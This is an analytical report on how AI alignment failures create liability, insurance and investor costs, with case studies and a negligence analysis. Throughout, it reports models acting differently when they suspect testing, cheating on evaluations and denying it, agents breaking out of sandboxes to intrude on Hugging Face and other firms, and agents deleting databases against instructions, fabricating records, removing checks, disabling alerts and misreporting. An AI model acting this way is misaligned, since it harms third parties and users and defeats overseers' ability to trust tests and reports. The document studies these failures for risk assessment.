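# Financial and regulatory risk from AI alignment failures: liability, insurance and investor exposure

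## Misaligned behaviour and the ways it costs money

AI alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. When alignment fails, the system does something neither group wanted, and the cost falls on the person harmed, the company that ran the system, the company that built it, an insurer, or the shareholders of any of these companies. Who pays depends on liability law, insurance contracts and the rules about what companies must tell investors. Most of these arrangements developed to deal with careless people and faulty products, well before software could plan and act by itself.

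AI agents make the problem pressing because an agent with access to a database or a bank account can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only once somebody relies on it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how insurers might cover agents, describes them as AI systems that take high-level instructions in ordinary language, form plans and then act with little or no human oversight. Trout and colleagues think the worst incidents are becoming more severe, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025.

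### Four sources of loss

Unreliability means that a system attempts its assigned task but makes mistakes. For example, a support chatbot might tell a customer about a refund policy that does not exist, and the company must then either honour the policy or dispute the customer's claim.

Misaligned behaviour is conduct that pursues something the developer or user did not intend. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent whose operator tells it to reduce cancellations. The agent finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates into harassment, while still doing well on the only measure its operator gave it.

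A security weakness lets an outsider steer the system. For example, a browsing agent might read an instruction that an attacker planted on a web page and start sending out private data. Misuse requires no fault in the model. An agent might run romance scams on hundreds of people because a fraudster told it to.

These categories overlap. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how a user told one of the company's agents not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as including monitoring notifications. OpenAI reports the case as misalignment, but a lawyer could just as easily call it a misunderstanding.

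Law and insurance mostly classify losses in other ways. A court hearing a complaint about the harassing agent would ask what harm the recipient suffered and whether the operator took reasonable care. It might never consider whether the agent made a mistake or pursued the wrong goal. Insurers classify losses by line of business. According to Trout and colleagues, the vast majority of the risk from agents now falls under existing cyber, professional liability and general liability policies, where nobody has priced it. Chocron and colleagues themselves divide agent harm by the operator's intent, which puts misread goals, faulty configuration and planted instructions in one category and only deliberate abuse in the other.

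The distinction between plain error, misuse and misaligned behaviour is still worth keeping, because it affects how well past evidence predicts future losses. A company can measure plain error by running the same task thousands of times and counting the mistakes. Misuse involves a responsible person, who may or may not be identifiable. Misaligned behaviour can depend on how the model classifies its own situation, including whether it classifies it as a test. In that case, the rate measured in testing may not match the rate in customers' use.

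### What makes a behaviour hidden

Hidden behaviour here means misaligned behaviour that did not appear in testing. The tests may have missed it, or the model may have acted differently because it recognised or suspected that it was being tested. Researchers call such recognition "evaluation awareness".

Tests can easily miss failures even when a model behaves the same way in testing and in use. Suppose a developer runs 1,800 independent trials and sees no failures. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the upper limit on the true failure rate, at 95% confidence, is three divided by the number of trials, or one in 600. A company whose agents carry out a million tasks a year could therefore have almost 1,700 failures a year, which would still be consistent with the test results. The rule also assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones. OpenAI concedes that no developer can test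 a model in every possible environment, and that some consequential failures may be too rare to show up in routine use or may need conditions that its existing tests do not cover.

A failure that shows up in testing is an ordinary business problem. The developer can retrain the model or block the action, an insurer can estimate how often the failure will happen and set the premium to match, and the company can describe it to customers and investors. The developer cannot target a failure that nobody has seen. An insurer can still add a margin for the unknown, and a company can warn in general terms that its models may misbehave, but neither can say how often or how badly.

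"Hidden" here means that the developer's tests did not expose the behaviour. If the tests exposed it and the developer kept quiet, the behaviour does not count as hidden, even though it would surprise customers. The difference can matter a great deal in court, where the dispute is often about what the defendant knew.

### How often models suspect a test

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. In one test reported by AISI, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, an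 Anthropic model, considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of a Chinese news site, gives the same figure.

This figure supports only limited conclusions. The model was in a test, so its suspicion was correct, and suspecting a test is different from acting on that suspicion. The figure does not measure how often the same model suspects a test during real work. Nearly every run contained the suspicion, so there were hardly any runs without it for comparison.

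Anthropic's own measurement is stricter and gives a lower number. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method from the model's system card, the safety document a developer publishes with a new model. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript of an automated behavioural audit. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the internal readings connect awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 96% and 43% figures measure different things, so neither corrects the other. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behaviour.

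Anthropic's results on behaviour look good. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment meant to confine the model), and in most of them the model could succeed only by breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox: 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. It also reported that Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and acknowledged that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

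Did the model improve, or did it learn to spot the test? The published numbers cannot settle this, though they do count somewhat against the idea that awareness explains everything. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same awareness score, 36% and 35%, and yet Mythos 5.1 broke the sandbox rules about six times as often. (The two sets of figures come from different tests, so the comparison is loose.)

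More direct evidence comes from telling a model that it is being tested and measuring how its behaviour changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards against misuse on Fable. In a test environment built to tempt the model, Fable 5.2 took an illegitimate shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the older Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The study took a couple of days and used a single artificial environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The pattern should still worry anyone who relies on test scores, because a model that behaves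 better when told it is being tested may misbehave more in use than its scores suggest.

OpenAI found the opposite pattern in some of its models. Those that reasoned a lot about the test itself, which the company calls metagaming, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. OpenAI points out that the scores were still of some use for comparing models, because models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in real use.

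A model can also cause harm when it wrongly suspects that its situation is simulated. In July 2026, during one of AISI's security tests, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

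Testers also cannot rely on a model to tell them that it knows it is being tested or that it has cheated. Anthropic noted in its system card for Mythos 5 that the model does not always put its awareness of testing into words. National Law Review's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They “Cheat”* summarises for lawyers an AISI study of cheating in tests of hacking ability. AISI found that every model it tested attempted to cheat, and that when questioned, the models admitted this and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI believed it had caught every attempt in the results it reported.

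All this adds an extra error to test scores, though they are still real evidence for anyone who has to price an agent. The size of that error is mostly unknown, and its direction seems to vary from model to model.

### The legal, insurance and securities terms

A developer builds the model, and a deployer uses it in its own business or product. One company can be both, as OpenAI is when it sells ChatGPT to the public.

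Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. It normally requires foreseeability, meaning that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated this kind of harm. Foreseeability is harder to prove when the AI system's behaviour was hidden. Under strict liability, the injured person must still prove the harm and its cause, and often a product defect, but not that anyone was careless.

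Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to other people, usually along with the cost of defending the claim. First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as the cost of rebuilding its systems. The premium is the price of the policy, and an exclusion is a clause that removes a stated kind of loss from the cover. Insurers call coverage silent when a policy covers an AI loss only because it never mentions AI, and affirmative when the policy expressly includes such losses. Trout and colleagues report that insurers have begun to write exclusions for AI, which protects the insurers but leaves a gap in their customers' cover.

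A risk factor is a company's statement, in a filing for investors, of something that could harm their investment. In one risk factor from the filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic warns that it has in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration in its rate of development until after it had happened, and may fail to do so again. The blogger thezvi quotes the warning in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

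### One loss, from deletion to share price

Consider an invented case. A listed company sells bookkeeping software to 2,000 businesses and runs an agent, built on another company's model, that tidies their records. One night the agent meets a batch of invoices that blocks its task. It deletes them, and then fills the gap with plausible substitutes and mentions this to nobody. No test had shown anything of the kind. (The invention is modest. OpenAI reports that its own audits have caught models removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user.)

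The customer, a wholesaler, discovers weeks later that it cannot collect $400,000 from its buyers, and claims that sum from the software company. It argues that a careful firm would have kept backups and denied the agent permission to delete. The software company replies that nobody could have foreseen such conduct from an agent that had passed every test. It may also seek a contribution from the model's developer, though their contract will probably determine how much it can recover. The wholesaler knows whom to sue, but a stranger whom an agent harms over the internet may see the damage and have no way of connecting it to an operator. Chocron and colleagues want model vendors to search their logs to make that connection.

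Next the software company notifies its insurer. If its professional liability policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer may well pay the loss minus the deductible, then ask for a higher premium at renewal. If the insurer added an AI exclusion at the last renewal, it refuses the claim and the company pays the whole amount. The cost of restoring the company's own systems falls under separate cover, if it is insured at all.

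If the invoices also named private individuals, a data-protection authority may ask what the agent could access, who supervised it and when the company noticed. The company would need lawyers and staff time to answer, even if no fine follows, and the wholesaler can sometimes use the answers as evidence in its lawsuit.

The company must now decide what to tell its shareholders. A loss of $400,000 is too small to matter to most listed companies, but its cause might matter because the same agent works for the other 1,999 customers. A filing that mentions only the possibility of AI errors now seems inadequate, so the company rewrites its risk factor or reports the incident.

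Investors then have to guess how often the agent will do this. If it happens to one customer in a hundred each year, the company faces 20 such claims, or $8 million annually. An investor who values the company at 15 times its yearly profit, and who expects the claims to continue without insurance, would reduce its value by $120 million, 300 times the original loss. If the true rate is one in a thousand, the reduction is $12 million. If the company can show that it has found the cause and fixed it, the reduction should be close to nothing. Investors could tell which of these figures to use if the company had a test that reliably reproduced the behaviour, but it does not yet have one for hidden behaviour.

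## What incidents up to late 2026 have cost

By August 2026, three AI developers had admitted that models had broken into the systems of at least five other organisations during tests. None of the five had published an account of its losses, though one had asked for $100 million. The most precise figures come from ordinary chatbot errors, so past cases are a poor guide to what misaligned behaviour costs.

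### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity. The models, running as agents, got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test. This is a fairly plain case of misaligned behaviour, since the agents pursued a score when OpenAI wanted to measure a skill. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to a research model it never meant to release. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public with more safeguards.

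Published figures for the length of the attack range from two and a half days to six. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's summary of its forensic work. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, the first at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, about four and a half days apart. The early actions took place on other parties' machines, and Hugging Face estimates that the agent spent roughly two and a half days inside its own infrastructure. OpenAI's log is consistent with this estimate, showing that the first internal data left a Hugging Face machine at 04:38 on 11 July.

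METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, counted roughly 700 agents attacking Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR may have started counting on 8 July, when, by OpenAI's account, agents first tried to fetch test material from the platform. Hugging Face's dates are the most useful for working out costs because they separate the whole campaign from the part that touched its systems.

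Once inside, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that they had accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test, and found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alarm at OpenAI flagged odd activity in its research systems, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. The two companies compared findings, and that day, a week after the last recorded action in the attack, OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were probably responsible. OpenAI told the public on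 21 July and stopped all work with the research model on 25 July.

OpenAI had received warnings before this. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to the same kind of test. The staff on call advised that the run could continue. Late on 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and the next day responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed its security tests on 7 July, one day before agents reached the internet again. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. If it had stopped the tests in June, it would probably have lost a few weeks of measurements and avoided everything that followed.

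### Victims that had noticed nothing

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the intrusions in six, or about one run in 23,500. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, had identified all three incidents by the next day, and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not detected anything, and it was still trying to reach the third.

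The damage varied widely. At one organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real, whereas Opus 4.7 reached the same conclusion in all four of its runs and continued.

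A company that doesn't know about an intrusion can't sue over it, notify its insurer or budget for the repair. These losses became known only because the developer searched its logs and told the victims, in one case nearly three months or more after the event. The public record therefore probably understates how often such intrusions happen, and outsiders can't calculate by how much.

Anthropic's view of the cause also shifted. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup gave them access. In July the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By 31 August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also named two alignment problems: motivated reasoning about whether the targets were real, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The losses seem to have required both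 operator error and misalignment, so a simple division of costs between the two would not work.

Much less is public about Meta's case. A Meta model, Muse Spark 1.1, broke into another company's systems during a security test. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, according to a letter from US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) to the company's chief executive. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the model had changed the victim's internal systems. Meta has not named the company or said whether data leaked, according to eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*.

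Meta ran its test with Irregular, an outside testing firm, as did Anthropic in all three of its incidents. Tests run with this one supplier therefore account for four of the five known victims. Irregular says no issues remain open in the Meta case.

### Agents that deleted their users' data

The intrusions harmed strangers. Two well-known data losses instead harmed people who had chosen to use the agent.

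In July 2025 an AI programming agent sold by Replit deleted the live database of an application that the software investor Jason Lemkin was building with it. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies, and Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised a refund. Lemkin had written a few days earlier that he had spent $607.70 on top of his subscription, which is a rough guide to the size of the refund.

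PocketOS makes software for car-rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, said that in April 2026 a coding agent running on Claude deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds. Staff began rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails, and rental companies had to serve customers whose reservations were missing. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data. Crane's account doesn't include a total for the lost time or business.

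It is debatable whether either agent was misaligned or merely mistaken. Replit's agent acted against an explicit instruction, which is some evidence of misalignment, whereas Crane's agent seems to have been trying to fix a technical problem and guessed badly. The financial loss depended on whether a usable copy of the data existed. When there is a copy, the loss is some hours or days of work, but without one the same deletion could have ended a small company. An estimate of how often agents delete data is therefore of limited use without information about how their users keep backups.

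### Two chatbot errors with sums attached

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him that he could apply for the discount after travelling, which contradicted the airline's policy. Air Canada refused him the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what its chatbot told him. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees, and Air Canada said it would comply.

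Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025. It says that Google's AI-written search summaries falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing it, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. It claims more than $110 million for harm to its business and reputation. That figure is the company's own, and such harm is hard to measure.

Both cases appear to involve unreliability rather than misaligned behaviour. Cost figures exist for them partly because the evidence was easy to collect. A customer could save the false statement and show what they did after reading it. A company that learned in late July that an agent had entered its systems in April starts with much less evidence.

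### Which costs have a figure

The costs fall into four groups: damages paid, damages claimed, repair and investigation, and halted work.

| Kind of cost | Incident | Sum | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages paid | Air Canada's chatbot | C$812.02 | Known; ordered by a tribunal |
| Damages paid | Replit's refund to Lemkin | No public figure | Promised by the chief executive |
| Damages claimed | Wolf River Electric's suit against Google | More than $110 million | Alleged |
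| Damages claimed | Hugging Face's request to OpenAI | $100 million of computing | Requested; not agreed in July 2026 |
| Repair and investigation | OpenAI's search of its logs | $4–15 million | Estimate by outside experts |
| Repair and investigation | Hugging Face's clean-up | No public figure | Work described, cost not given |
| Repair and investigation | The organisations that Anthropic's and Meta's models entered | No public figure | Victims unnamed |
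| Repair and investigation | PocketOS's rebuilding of its records | No public figure | Data later recovered |
| Halted work | OpenAI's pause announced in August 2026 | No public figure | OpenAI refers to "great cost" |
| Halted work | OpenAI's pause of 20 September to 1 October 2026 | No public figure | Dates known |
| Halted work | Anthropic's pauses after July 2026 | No public figure | "Several weeks" for some training |

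People harmed in these incidents are known to have received very little money. OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face published accounts of the intrusions over the summer of 2026, and none mentions a lawsuit by a victim or a settlement with one. A private settlement reached since then might not be public.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for a full record of what the agents did and $100 million worth of computing, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. OpenAI had agreed to neither request at the time, and The Next Web stresses that neither was a lawsuit. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Delangue as strongly believing that OpenAI had no malicious intent, though his company had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

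The $100 million is the amount Delangue requested, not a measure of the damage. The intrusion lasted two and a half days, and he asked for about a year's worth of revenue. According to The Stack, Hugging Face's annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current subscriptions) had reached $100 million that summer. The request would also cost OpenAI less than $100 million to meet if Delangue meant computing at OpenAI's list prices. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has a 70% margin over its computing costs, which would put its cost closer to $30 million.

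Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and hired outside forensic specialists. Commercial AI models refused to help analyse the attack because their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker, so staff used a freely downloadable Chinese model on their own machines. They finished in hours what would usually take days, which probably reduced the cost of the response. The cost of the specialists and of staff working around the clock is not public.

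Other companies had smaller clean-ups. In a July update to its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, one as a relay and another to store data. OpenAI had seen no evidence of wider harm to those services, but each provider presumably had to check its systems, and the maker of the software the agents exploited had to fix its flaws.

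Three experts in AI infrastructure told Fortune that the computing alone for OpenAI's own investigation was worth between $4 million and $15 million, and probably about $7 million. OpenAI was using AI agents to read its records and had gone through more than 7 billion logs. The range is wide because the experts did not know whether the company was using older chips, which would put the cost near the bottom, or newer ones, which would put it near the top. The estimate leaves out lawyers, staff and the security firm CrowdStrike, which OpenAI hired to check its findings. It also dates from 7 August, almost three weeks before OpenAI published its technical report, so the final bill was probably higher.

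Halted work may well have cost more than all of this. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many other research tasks had stopped until engineers could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no sum.

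Suppose, for illustration, that a new model would add $5 million a day to a developer's profit. If a two-week pause delayed its release by the same amount, the developer would lose $70 million in profit, ten times the central estimate for OpenAI's log search. The actual loss could be much lower, because a company can put idle chips to other uses and may catch up later.

OpenAI also cited more than one reason for pausing training: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI did not regard the new safeguards as a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. Some of the delay would therefore have happened anyway and should not be counted in the cost of the incident, but nobody outside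 the company has the information to separate it out.

The second pause is easier to connect to a specific event. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company gave the dates in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. This pause was slightly shorter than the two-week halt in reinforcement learning, but broader because it covered evaluation as well as training.

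Anthropic also paused outside security tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but that effort began in April, before anyone had found the intrusions, so it does not count as a cost of them.

Some costs continue after the work resumes. OpenAI now monitors far more of its training and testing, and estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. On that estimate, a developer that spends $35 million a year running monitored models would pay another $7 million a year to monitor them, as much as the central estimate for OpenAI's whole log search.

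## Negligence: was hidden behaviour foreseeable?

In the United States, a company seeking to recover the cost of data or working time lost to somebody else's AI agent will most likely claim negligence. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026), Ramakrishnan describes negligence as the only kind of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs outside contract) that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

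Hidden behaviour makes a negligence claim harder to win, because the harm must have been foreseeable and the developer can argue that its tests showed no sign of the behaviour.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

The plaintiff, the person who sues, must show that five things are more likely true than not:

- The defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care.
- The defendant breached that duty by failing to take reasonable care.
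- The injury would not have happened without the breach (factual causation).
- The breach and the injury are closely enough connected for liability to be fair (proximate causation).
- The injury is of a kind that courts compensate.

Negligence is a matter of state law, so the details vary. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, explains that courts consider foreseeability when deciding duty, which is a question for the judge, and breach and proximate cause, which usually go to a jury. This division affects how much a claim is likely to cost. If the judge finds no duty, the case ends early and the defendant pays little beyond legal fees, but a defendant whose case looks likely to reach a jury has a strong reason to settle.

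Legal scholars disagree about how much of an obstacle duty is. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) calls it a non-issue in most negligence cases, because modern courts recognise a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks. Abungu relies on a survey of case law by Jonathan Cardi, who found that nearly all state courts considered foreseeability when deciding duty, and that most looked closely at the particular plaintiff's injury or risk. Both accounts could be right, because duty is easy to establish for a well-known risk such as a car crash, while a defendant has much more reason to contest it when an AI agent has invented a set of invoices.

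### The Hand formula and one more round of testing

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test for breach in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A defendant should have taken a precaution if its burden, B, was less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

P is the probability a reasonable person would have estimated at the time. Few jurors will do the arithmetic, but the formula shows which facts matter.

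Suppose a developer is about to release a bookkeeping agent, and one more round of testing would cost $3 million, including the delay. Given what the developer knows, there is a 4% chance that the agent has a flaw that makes it delete records. Such a flaw would cost customers $200 million before anyone fixed it, so the expected loss is $8 million. If the extra round were certain to find the flaw, the developer would be negligent to skip it.

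The round of testing might miss the flaw, so the $8 million has to be multiplied by the chance of finding it. The round is worth its cost only if that chance is above 37.5%. The chance also matters for factual causation, because the plaintiff must show that running the test would probably have prevented the harm.

| Chance that the round finds the flaw | Expected saving | Negligent to skip it? | Would it probably have prevented the harm? |
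|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1.6 million | No | No |
| 40% | $3.2 million | Yes | No |
| 60% | $4.8 million | Yes | Yes |

If more testing would have had only a 40% chance of detecting the flaw, the plaintiff loses even though the developer was careless. Choi expects developers to argue that additional safety measures could not have prevented the injury, and hidden behaviour makes that argument more plausible. If a model recognises tests and behaves well in them, more testing is less likely to detect the flaw, which weakens the case that the developer should have done it. This result is perverse because such a model is more dangerous than one whose flaws show up in tests.

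A plaintiff can avoid much of this difficulty by pointing to a different precaution. Suppose that for $500,000 the developer could have made every deletion reversible for 30 days, and that this would have prevented 90% of the loss. The expected saving is $7.2 million, and it doesn't depend on what any test would have revealed. Nor does the value of backups and tight permissions. A plaintiff with a hidden-behaviour claim should therefore probably base it mainly on the missing safeguards and only secondarily on the missing tests.

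In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) similarly applies the formula to further training and human oversight. On this account, relying on an imperfect agent is acceptable if further precautions would cost more than the improvement is worth.

Courts have some ways to close the causation gap. Abungu points out that they have sometimes shifted the burden of proof to a defendant whose own conduct deprived the plaintiff of evidence, as in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a case about drownings in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard. A developer that failed to log its agent's actions might bear the same burden. Herbosch looks to medical malpractice, where courts already decide cases in which the patient might not have recovered even with proper care.

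A developer will probably also say that it tested as thoroughly as its competitors. Choi explains that under the ordinary standard of reasonable care, this is not enough if the whole industry takes too few precautions, although a reasonable developer need not adopt cutting-edge research. Doctors and lawyers face a standard of customary care, which makes them liable only if they depart from an established practice in their field. Choi thinks this standard may suit AI developers better because their methods are still changing quickly.

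The choice between customary and reasonable care could decide a hidden-behaviour case. Anthropic examines its models' internal activity for signs that they have detected a test. A competitor that does not do this would probably avoid liability under customary care until the practice is widespread, but under reasonable care a jury could find against it sooner. Customary care also looks less attractive when a few companies build the most capable models, because they would in effect set their own legal standard.

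### Two descriptions of the same accident

In the hypothetical bookkeeping case, the defendant will describe the exact chain of events, from the blocked task to the fabricated invoices, and say that nobody could have foreseen it. The plaintiff will say that an agent with permission to delete records might delete the wrong ones. Both descriptions are accurate, and the outcome may depend on which one the court adopts.

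Existing law mostly favours the general description. Abungu repeats an example of Cardi's in which two friends drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but both were equally negligent because they created the same range of risks. For proximate cause, courts ask whether the injury was of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk. A claim can still fail at this stage if the harm resulted from an unexpected chain of events, or if it reached someone the defendant could not have expected to endanger.

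Herbosch argues that only the category of harm has to be foreseeable. Everybody knows that AI agents make errors, and the likely effects of an error are usually clear from the agent's job. This is persuasive for a bookkeeping agent. But the argument depends partly on the premise that current systems are "weak" AI, limited to specific tasks with easily identified harms, and Herbosch concedes that greater autonomy may change the answer. The premise poorly describes the general-purpose agents of late 2026, which may both write software and negotiate with suppliers. The more jobs an agent can do, the more kinds of harm its developer would have to anticipate.

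Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, would apply a similarly broad test to proximate cause. As Abungu summarises the proposal, a developer should be liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. Choi also doubts that a developer can treat its own model as an independent actor that breaks the chain of causation, because the developer is likely to remain responsible for releasing a volatile system without proper controls. California has passed a statute that prevents defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence, but they may still be able to argue that the harm itself was unforeseeable.

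A broad test needs some limit, because if the relevant category is "software causes harm", every accident is foreseeable and the requirement excludes no claims. One sensible limit is to describe the harm only as precisely as the missing precaution requires. Backups protect against deletion whatever the agent's reason for deleting, so in a case about missing backups the agent's strange reason is irrelevant. If the complaint is that the developer never tested for blackmail, the plaintiff should have to show that a careful developer would have thought of blackmail. This fits how courts already analyse breach, by looking at the risk that the defendant's conduct created.

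Court rulings on foreseeability are hard to predict. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) call foreseeability a somewhat vague and flexible concept, and note that judges sometimes find an injury unforeseeable because liability for it seems unfair. They expect that states may disagree with one another, as states have on whether gun makers are liable for shootings.

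Carro and Lagnado (2026) provide some evidence of how jurors might react. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, they told 50 people about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 and the user's at 42, and rated foreseeability at 68 for the AI and 38 for the user. In another experiment, where the user ordered the hacking, participants assigned more of the causal role to the user. In a version that included the developer, participants also rated the developer's causal role as high, despite its distance from the hacking.

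This suggests that a developer can't count on jurors to see its model's conduct as nobody's fault, but it is weak evidence about verdicts. The participants read a short story with undisputed facts, and they could blame the AI itself, which no plaintiff can sue. A real jury hears from experts on both sides, receives instructions on the law and must decide whether a company was careless.

### Whether test results give a developer notice

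A developer might publish a safety report in which its model blackmails a fictional executive during a test, or conceals a mistake from its user. If the released model later does something similar, Ramakrishnan thinks the developer cannot say that it was unforeseeable, at least for fraud, because researchers have already observed highly deceptive behaviour by frontier models in tests.

*Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023) offers some support. New York's highest court allowed a claim that an investment bank had negligently supervised an employee who defrauded an outsider. The court stressed that the bank knew, or should have known, of the risk from the employee's past behaviour. A model's test record is fairly similar to an employee's past behaviour. The analogy is weaker if the developer staged the test to provoke bad behaviour, or has retrained the model since.

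A report should count as stronger notice the more closely its findings match the accident. The fabricated records that OpenAI found in its audits are nearly the same as what the bookkeeping agent produced. A report of blackmail in a simulated office scenario would give very little notice that an agent might delete invoices.

The same report can also help the developer, since it shows that the company looked for problems. Under the Hand formula, a bad test result raises P, the probability of harm, and therefore the amount of precaution the developer owes, but it doesn't prove that the developer failed to take that precaution. A company that finds blackmail in tests has a respectable defence if it then restricts what the model can do with email, but it faces a serious risk of being found negligent if it publishes the finding and still releases the model with unrestricted access to customers'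 inboxes.

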